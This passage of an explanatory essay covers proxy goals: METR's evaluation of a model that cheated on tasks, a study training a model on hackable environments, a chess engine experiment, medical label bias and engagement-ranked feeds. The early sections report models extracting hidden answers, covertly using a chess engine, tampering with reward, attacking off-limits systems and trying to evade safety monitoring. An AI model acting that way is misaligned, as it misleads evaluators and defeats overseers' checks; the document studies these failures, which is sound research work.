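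Such mistakes make it hard for an evaluator to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

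METR was trying to estimate Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve to the success rates at different task lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

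| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | What the rule assumes if the aim is to measure ability |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model could not have solved these tasks honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) | The model would have done as well on these tasks as on others of the same length |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | The model could have solved all these tasks honestly |

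A hypothetical example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, succeeding honestly on four, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent (four out of six) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is shorter than these tasks at the first rate and longer at the other two. If these are the longest tasks available, an evaluator who uses either of the higher rates has to extrapolate beyond the data.

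METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is right if the question is whether the model did the task as set. But a model may cheat on a task it could have solved, perhaps because cheating is quicker, and the rule then underestimates its ability. Counting cheating as success can overestimate ability, since finding a leaked answer takes different skills from writing the program. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

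METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The two lower figures depend on how much of the cheating it detected, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A horizon of 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

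Counting only passes would have given the largest of the three figures. The problem extends beyond Sol and beyond programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model can score highly through unintended actions. Every model they tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest.

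### Training on faulty tasks

An evaluator who detects cheating can mark the run as a failure, but if a model cheats during training and nobody notices, it is rewarded and becomes more likely to do something similar again. To study the effects, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model in the class of Anthropic's Opus models. They used large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production training environments that they knew to be open to reward hacking. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run at a company that had not invested heavily in preventing and detecting reward hacking.

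The model learned to hack its training tasks, and the behaviour carried over to other graded tasks, where it took more serious forms. In simulated security evaluations, the model tried to get the answers by attacking systems that its instructions had put off limits. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. In its written reasoning, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

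The model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader, or where misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task it was working on. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of the study, the model refused ordinary requests for help with serious harm, as the regular Opus did. But the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that a grader would score its answer and making the grader clearly visible.

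*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports a similar pattern in two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. After training on hackable coding tasks, both models also hacked coding tasks with a different structure, but showed essentially no undesired behaviour where they could neither see nor guess a reward. But earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited in *Avalon-M1*, reported that hacking in production coding environments led to broader misalignment, including sabotage. How far the effect spreads therefore seems to depend on the model and how its developers train it, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

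Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents involving AI agents. Their comparison of the model before and after training supports this, but it does not alone separate the effect of faulty tasks from the effect of so much reinforcement learning. The security evaluations were also simulations.

Because the problem's spread is limited, people who use such a model for ordinary conversation may never encounter it, which is reassuring but also means they could not warn anyone about it. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that anything was wrong with the model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a simpler case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. An agent earned a reward for collecting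 a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. While the coin stayed there, nobody could detect the mistake from the agent's score.

### A chess test with an ambiguous instruction

Some of what looks like cheating may be a reasonable interpretation of a vague instruction. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested this informally by repeating a chess experiment that Dean Valentine had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under the instructions, the evaluation concerned "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. Astra had access to a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves. It used the engine in all 20 runs without disclosing this in its final answers, winning 19 games and drawing one.

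Hoang doubted that "your ability" had only one reasonable meaning for a model that OpenAI had explicitly trained to use tools. In a second version, the phrase linked to a short definition of one's own ability as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or tools. Astra read it at the start of all five runs, never used the engine and lost every game.

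Astra scored almost perfectly with the original wording, but the evaluators learned nothing from that score about how well it played chess unaided. Its score of zero with the definition was more informative.

Hoang then looked for the shortest wording that would work, testing 41 versions three times each and the five most promising in ten new runs each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one run in ten. Three very short definitions that mentioned reasoning reduced it to none in ten, but with the definition "Your own knowledge", Astra still used the engine in three of its ten runs.

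The effect of the definition is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the wording made no difference, the probability that the five runs in which the model did not use the engine would be exactly the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130. How well the definition works is much less certain. Even a model that used the engine in 45 per cent of its games would play five in a row without it about one time in 20. The test covers only one model and one game, and Hoang did not establish that the technical set-up was equivalent to Valentine's.

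Hoang argues that the result weakens the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule, but concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves. Brendan Long, commenting on the post, replied that a system which needs such exact wording is dangerous to use, because Hoang could try different phrasings until one worked, while someone using AI for a practical purpose has to know in advance that it will do what they intend. The two positions are compatible, since the instruction was ambiguous and most people will not test 41 versions of an instruction.

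Wording is probably not the whole explanation either, because differences between models evidently mattered in an earlier chess experiment. For *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), researchers instructed several models to win against a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game by default, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

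In Hoang's test, the person who set the task noticed the ambiguity and removed it, and nobody else had a stake in the game, so this was not collaborative goal-setting. The test shows that a clearer goal can change what an agent does, but it gives no evidence on whether affected people would be good at making goals clearer.

### What a clearer goal can repair

A clearer goal can fix an incomplete target if someone knows what is missing. Hoang knew that the moves had to come from the model's own reasoning, and maintainers know that a patch needs documentation and must follow the project's standards.

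Putting such knowledge into the instructions may not be enough. In its 2025 comparison, METR told the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, yet three of the four patches that passed the tests still had formatting or similar problems. For an agent to learn such requirements in training, they have to affect its score. METR says a language model could perhaps judge qualities that tests cannot capture, but its rating would be another proxy. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes graders that run automatically from those that apply a written rubric. As Astral Codex Ten understands his view, agents can hack the first kind but can only flatter or game the second. Using a language model as a judge might therefore replace crude exploitation with a subtler kind.

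Clearer goals help much less when an agent exploits the check. Everyone involved in METR's evaluation of Sol knew what the tasks were for, and some forms of cheating, as METR defines it, break a rule of the task. The model that Qi and colleagues trained was told explicitly which systems were out of bounds, but it attacked out-of-bounds systems anyway. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related trend in an artificial test. As reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities continued, the model gave more weight to hints about reward and less to direct instructions. If this happens more widely, instructions will have less influence on agents as they become more capable.

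The chess test is a partial exception. An engine-assisted win would still have scored 1 after Hoang added the definition, so the instruction prevented the exploit without a change to the check. That worked for a model that apparently gave the instruction some weight, but it is no substitute for fixing the check. Qi and colleagues recommend that companies search their training environments for weaknesses, monitor what models do in them, and use general techniques to limit the harm from any hacking that still occurs. This work falls to engineers who can see the training runs.

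Maintainers can still help by reviewing patches, even when they don't set the goals. A maintainer who reads a patch can see that it does not fix the bug even though it passed every test, just as the patients in the ambulance queue knew that the official waiting time was wrong. Reporting the problem can alert developers to a faulty test, provided that the developers treat the report as evidence against the score.

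## Patients' needs measured by cost, and pain measured by X-ray

A fault in a medical measure is harder to spot than one in a coding test, because it may show up only when someone compares thousands of patients. A programmer who suspects that a coding test is faulty can read the patch that passed it. To build a medical prediction model, developers pick one fact recorded about each past patient, the *label*, and train the model to predict it from the other facts. The label is the model's proxy, so choosing a label amounts to setting a goal. Studies from 2019 and 2021 show how much can depend on that choice.

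### Extra care for the most expensive patients

Many American health systems run programmes that offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial one.

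Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the manufacturer used future cost to represent need. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The health system in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked family doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

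Obermeyer and colleagues compared these scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

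Cost understated Black patients' needs because they received less care than equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. Less of the spending on their care went to specialists and planned hospital surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Earlier research suggests several reasons why insurance did not close the gap, including transport, inflexible jobs, child care, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Because untreated illness produces no bill, the cost target left it out.

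The score nevertheless predicted cost well for both groups. The relevant test is *calibration*, which asks whether patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y whatever their race:

average Y at score R among Black patients = average Y at score R among White patients

This was roughly true when Y was cost: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. It was false when Y was the number of chronic illnesses.

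A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose two patients have the same five illnesses. One sees her specialists regularly and will cost $9,000 next year. The other can't take time off work for appointments and will cost $7,200. A perfect predictor of cost ranks the first patient higher, so she gets the programme's last place. More data would not change this, because the predictions are already correct. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model because cost reliably measures how much care people use.

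The target itself was incomplete in this case, and nobody exploited a check the way the coding agents did. The doctors who reviewed the software's suggestions did little to make up for the incomplete target. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, which was not significantly different statistically from the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent, though this simulation ignores the administrative limits on whom doctors could enrol.

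### What a new label changed

To estimate the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A working algorithm could not be expected to match this figure, because the simulation used health information that nobody has in advance.

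They then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the top 3 per cent of patients under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
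|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find, but the differences in accuracy were modest. The share of Black patients almost doubled between the first model and the third.

Both the health systems and the patients they overlooked stood to gain from a better proxy. Health systems run these programmes partly to save money, so cost was a reasonable choice of label. But the programmes save money by preventing medical crises, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that cared only about savings therefore had reason to prefer avoidable cost to total cost. That change alone would have raised the share of Black patients by about half (middle row).

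That may help explain why the manufacturer cooperated when the researchers contacted it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested changing only the model's label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the new label, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

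This figure measures bias in the ranking, not patients enrolled or illnesses prevented. When the researchers published, they and the manufacturer were still working towards a version for general use. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may still look healthy under the new label, because a chronic condition enters the record only when someone diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis, caused by poor care and barriers to access, among the sources of biased medical labels.

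Obermeyer and colleagues corrected the proxy without consulting patients. Patients might have exposed part of the problem earlier, since someone who skips appointments because of child care knows that a small bill doesn't mean good health. But they could hardly have measured the bias, because many did not know such software existed, and the bias became visible only when researchers compared scores with illness across almost 50,000 people.

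*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) discusses the same case and recommends that developers work with the people their algorithms are likely to affect, who can advise on ethical questions and historical context. Here, patients could have explained why care did not reach them, but someone with access to the records still had to find out how much this distorted the score.

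### Training a model on reported pain

The second study took its target from patients themselves. Radiologists usually grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a painful joint disease, from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Doctors developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients whose knees have the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, in which case psychological and social support might help. Or the grade might miss physical damage that physiotherapy, medication or surgery could treat.

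In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues, two of whom had worked on the cost study, published a test of these explanations in *Nature Medicine*. They used X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants answered a questionnaire at up to five visits over four years about their pain during activities such as straightening the knee. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. The data contained 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit.

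Pierson's team trained a neural network on 2,877 of these patients and tested it on the other 1,295. The network saw only the X-ray and had to predict the patient's pain score. It also had to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. For each example, training reduced the quantity

(pain score − predicted pain score)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on the 19 features)

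where λ sets how much the radiologists' features count. Their judgements helped the network to learn what to look for in an X-ray, but the team chose the final settings by accuracy on pain alone.

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Among patients with the same radiologists' grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9 per cent of the original gap (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 16). Among patients with the same network score, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43 per cent (33 to 56). The network score also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grade did.

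The result depended partly on whose reports the network had learned from. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade.

These numbers suggest that much of the unexplained pain has a source in the knee, but the researchers could not identify that source because they could not determine which features the network was using. A network can also find patterns in an X-ray that have nothing to do with disease. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which a network learned to use knee X-rays to predict, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoided refried beans.

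Pierson's team checked for several misleading clues of this kind. The network's score still predicted pain after they allowed for race, income and education, and also after they allowed for body mass index, the clinic that took the image and other factors. These checks make it unlikely that the network had merely learned to recognise who was Black or poor, but they can't rule out misleading clues that the team didn't test for.

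In the cost study, researchers replaced one kind of administrative record with another, while in the knee study, researchers used patients' own accounts of their pain as the target. But the patients did not fully set the goal, because researchers decided to predict pain and chose the questionnaire, and the patients answered its fixed questions. The patients also had no say in how anyone would use the model. Their role was closer to rating results than to choosing a measure or holding a veto.

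### If treatment depended on reported pain

A pain score is also a proxy, because patients want less pain and a knee that works, while the score depends on the wording of the questions and on how each person uses the scale. It is still a better proxy than cost. A hospital can check whether a low bill means good health by examining the patient, but nobody can check a pain report against a better source, because evidence of how much something hurts ultimately comes from the person it hurts. The reports also carried information about future pain. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose network score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

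The participants were answering for research, so they presumably had little to gain by exaggerating their pain. That could change if treatment depended on their answers. Pierson's team simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for possible replacement if the patient reports severe pain (a score of 86.1 or lower) and the X-ray shows severe disease. Judging the X-ray by the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 per cent, while the total number of knees classed as severe stayed the same.

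Under either version, a patient who would honestly report a score of 90 has a reason to report 85. The X-ray part of the rule is harder to manipulate, since exaggerating pain does not change the image. But this protection would weaken if developers retrained the network on reports from patients who knew that surgery was at stake. If well-informed patients exaggerated more than others, the network would learn to treat features typical of their knees as signs of pain, and the proxy would then favour them.

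Hospitals could also distort the measure. A hospital paid for improving pain scores could prescribe more opioids, which might improve the scores without treating the cause of the pain. This is a particular concern for the patients the study was about, because in the same data Black patients' odds of taking opioids were already about twice those of other patients, and their odds of having knee surgery were lower.

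The opposite danger is that doctors would trust the network more than the patient. Its score explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain (the grade explained 10 per cent), so many people in severe pain must have X-rays that the network scores as mild. If doctors could refuse treatment because of a low score alone, they would be using a model built from patients' reports to overrule a patient's report. Pierson's team suggested using the network as an aid to doctors, and it isn't accurate enough for a larger role. Doctors could reasonably count a high score in favour of treatment, but a low one is a poor reason to dismiss a patient's case.

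### Label choice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since built methods for examining labels before they train a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests one such method, AEquity, on the cost case. The researchers started with a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, and labelled each patient by total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. They report that AEquity needed only 3 per cent of the available data to identify which label minimised the bias. The 2019 comparison can therefore be repeated with much less data, provided that somebody has already included a suitable label among those being compared. Patients could contribute at that stage by naming outcomes that the hospital doesn't record.

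*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same programme to study the choice of inputs. The choice matters when the label is biased, because an input such as the number of past specialist visits may improve a prediction of cost mainly by showing who has good access to care.

Other recent work deals with missing labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) looks at predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, where only patients whom doctors chose to test have a confirmed diagnosis. Labels taken from past official decisions about welfare raise the same problem. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compares ways of filling in unknown outcomes when predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. Each relies on assumptions that are unverifiable or false in practice, so there may be no principled way to choose between them. If the choice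 is partly arbitrary, technical expertise alone is a weak reason to leave it to the designers.

Patient-reported targets have advanced more slowly. Questionnaires that record patients' views of their own health, without a clinician's interpretation, are common in medicine, but *Using artificial intelligence to predict patient outcomes from patient-reported outcome measures* (2025) found no systematic guidance on using them to predict outcomes with AI. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (2026) varies the label in models that predict depression. It warns that a model trained on the diagnoses clinicians enter in the record reproduces a practice of ranking the clinician's interpretation above what patients report.

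Models that predict the course of knee osteoarthritis still target structural change more often than symptoms. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that predict how the disease will develop, whereas Pierson predicted current pain. The target was structural change visible in images in 14 of the studies, patients' symptoms alone in only two, and a combination of both in five.

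Eight studies predicted surgery, and their models had the highest median accuracy. They scored 0.87, against 0.79 for symptoms and 0.78 for structure, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gillani and colleagues caution that surgery also reflects access to care. A developer who picked the label that was easiest to predict would choose surgery and repeat the mistake of the cost algorithm. The 33 studies are also not independent tests, because 32 trained their models on the dataset that Pierson's team used. Only 27 per cent checked their models on outside data.

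A larger set of records gives some idea of which patients such a label would miss. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 patients of an American health system into three groups by age, X-ray severity, reported pain and other illnesses. One group reported much more pain than their X-rays would suggest. Their median pain score was about 8 out of 10, and 54 per cent of them were Black. The group with the most severe X-rays had a median score of about 4, and 29 per cent of them were Black.

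Patients in the high-pain group were less likely to have a knee replacement later than those in the group with severe X-rays, even after the researchers adjusted for X-ray severity, reported pain, age, sex and race. The data do not establish that surgery would have helped them or that they wanted it. But a model trained to predict surgery from these records would tend to give patients like them lower scores, and anyone who used those scores to measure need would rank them behind the patients with severe X-rays. A deep-learning model estimated the Kellgren–Lawrence X-ray grades in the dataset, so AI was automating a measure that Pierson's team had found inadequate.

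Training a model on reported pain instead of surgery would still leave out patients whose pain was not recorded. Of the 33,553 patients with knee osteoarthritis in these records, 13,523 (about four in ten) had no knee pain score within 90 days of their X-ray.

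## Social media feeds ranked by engagement or by what users say they want

Social media companies use what users clicked on, replied to and watched to estimate what they want to see. These records can differ from what users want, just as medical bills record the care people received, which is not always the care they needed.

### How a platform ranks posts

Twitter (now X) has about 42 million daily users, who write some 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform's software removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and ranks them. The company earns its money from advertising, so it wants to keep people entertained. That aim is too vague to decide between two posts, so the software predicts *engagement*, meaning actions such as liking, replying and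 watching. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, count ten types of engagement in Twitter's ranking formula of April 2023, one of which was staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X has published since, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds a user will spend looking at a post.

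The table takes two imaginary posts, with invented percentages, and applies four of the weights listed in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

| Predicted action | Weight | A friend's holiday photo | An insult to the user's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 2% |
| Repost | 1 | 4% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 8% |
| Profile click | 12 | 1% | 3% |
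| **Score** | | **0.45** | **1.47** |

The insult easily outscores the photo on these four actions. Even if the user were certain to like the photo, its score would rise only to 0.80. The full formula also lowers a post's score for predicted negative feedback, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. But a user may write a furious reply, look up the author and then wish she had never seen the post, without giving any such feedback, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. Accounts of the weights differ. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* gives a reply the weight of 27 reposts, double the figure used here, which would widen the insult's lead.

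What people see depends on the data an algorithm is trained on as well as its formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that two different algorithms trained on the same data behave much more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data, because the patterns come from what users did. If users have often argued with insults, the software will predict that they will do so again.

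### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether this happens with real users. They distinguish *revealed preferences*, which a platform infers from behaviour, from *stated preferences*, which people express when asked. Some users choose to follow angry accounts, so an angry feed does not by itself show a gap between the two. To account for this, the researchers compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed of the latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. A user might still prefer the angriest tweets from those accounts, so the researchers also asked users for their stated preferences on every tweet.

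In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. They reported what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and how they themselves now felt about that side.

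The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers of political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the political side the author opposes | +0.24 |
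| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement had some value as a proxy for what users wanted. Overall, users liked Twitter's engagement-ranked selection slightly better than the chronological one, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. The proxy failed on politics, where the ranking picked tweets that users wanted less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent longer on the platform with the engagement ranking, so time spent gave the company no reason to suspect a problem.

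The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets in a survey instead of scrolling through them. They may also have misjudged authors' emotions, though GPT-4's labels for the same tweets gave broadly similar results. The audit covers a single point in time and does not show a lasting change in people's opinions of the other side.

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar mismatch by comparing the personal values of 715 American users, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 (rankings in opposite order) to 1 (rankings in the same order), users' values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what X's ranking promoted from among those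 posts. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies may be the explanation. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but X has weighted them up to 27 times as heavily as likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with a post, the software shows them more posts like it, and they argue again. The researchers have not tested this causally, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people.

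### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' answers. Each person had rated about twenty tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those chosen by Twitter's ranking, and readers' own feelings changed in the same direction. The new feed was also less partisan and contained less political hostility.

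Most of that last improvement came from showing fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. In the two-post example, the insult to the user's party would disappear, but an equally nasty insult to the other party might well stay. The new feed was no better than Twitter's at improving users' opinions of the other side.

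Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while ranking by engagement increased it. A preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate. If so, people who get what they say they want will hear less from their opponents. That possibility complicates the idea that clicks express impulses and survey answers express better judgement.

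Users could give only three possible answers about each tweet, so many tweets tied. The researchers tested a version that settled ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But the researchers chose the tie-breaking rule, and users had said only which tweets they wanted, so designers who adopted the rule would be adding a social goal of their own.

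The side effect may be smaller on a real platform. The simulated feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Nobody used the new feed, so the study doesn't show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried to change its target for the sake of users' well-being. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting this was better for people than passively watching videos and other professional content. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more value from that time.

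Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and Facebook feared that people might eventually leave.

The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers adjusted the points according to how close the people were to each other. Time on the platform fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 found that the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that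 the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Publishers and political parties had started to write for the formula. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One post, about things "almost all white people are guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

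A comment between friends may be good evidence of a meaningful exchange, but a quarrel among 16,000 strangers also produces comments. Parties could therefore exploit the measure without breaking any rules. Some that did so told Facebook that they disliked the result and worried about its effects on democracy.

One fix that Facebook's staff proposed was to stop boosting posts that the software predicted would attract comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of users. The company did this for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, and early tests suggested that it reduced false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing but not to a broad change. According to her memo, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the measure that the change was meant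 to fix.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in America had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that any optimisation gets exploited in some way and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

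Stone's point is partly fair. The parties and BuzzFeed described their own experience, and BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the ranking. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent after the autumn of 2017, but that was also a period of conflict over Catalan independence. The evidence that people changed what they posted is stronger than the evidence that the ranking divided whole countries. Well-being was the stated reason for the change, but Hagey and Horwitz mention no measurement of it.

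By then Facebook had heard from users, publishers, political parties and its own staff, so it would probably have learned little from more consultation. None of these groups could make the company change its ranking formula.

### Surveys, settings and authority over the metric

Proposals to give users more of a say often combine measures that give them very different amounts of power.

The most limited approach is to ask users about single posts, for example "How interested are you in this post?" Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict users' answers to such surveys and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. But platforms still rank mainly by engagement, and survey answers are harder to predict than clicks because there is far less data on them.

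The platform also decides how much weight to give users' survey answers. Suppose it adds a survey term to the two-post example, worth +1 for the photo and −1 for the insult. The photo ranks first only if the term's weight is above about 0.51. At a weight of 0.4, the user still sees the insult first, even though she has said clearly that she doesn't want it. The predicted answer is also a proxy, like the ratings that companies use to train chatbots.

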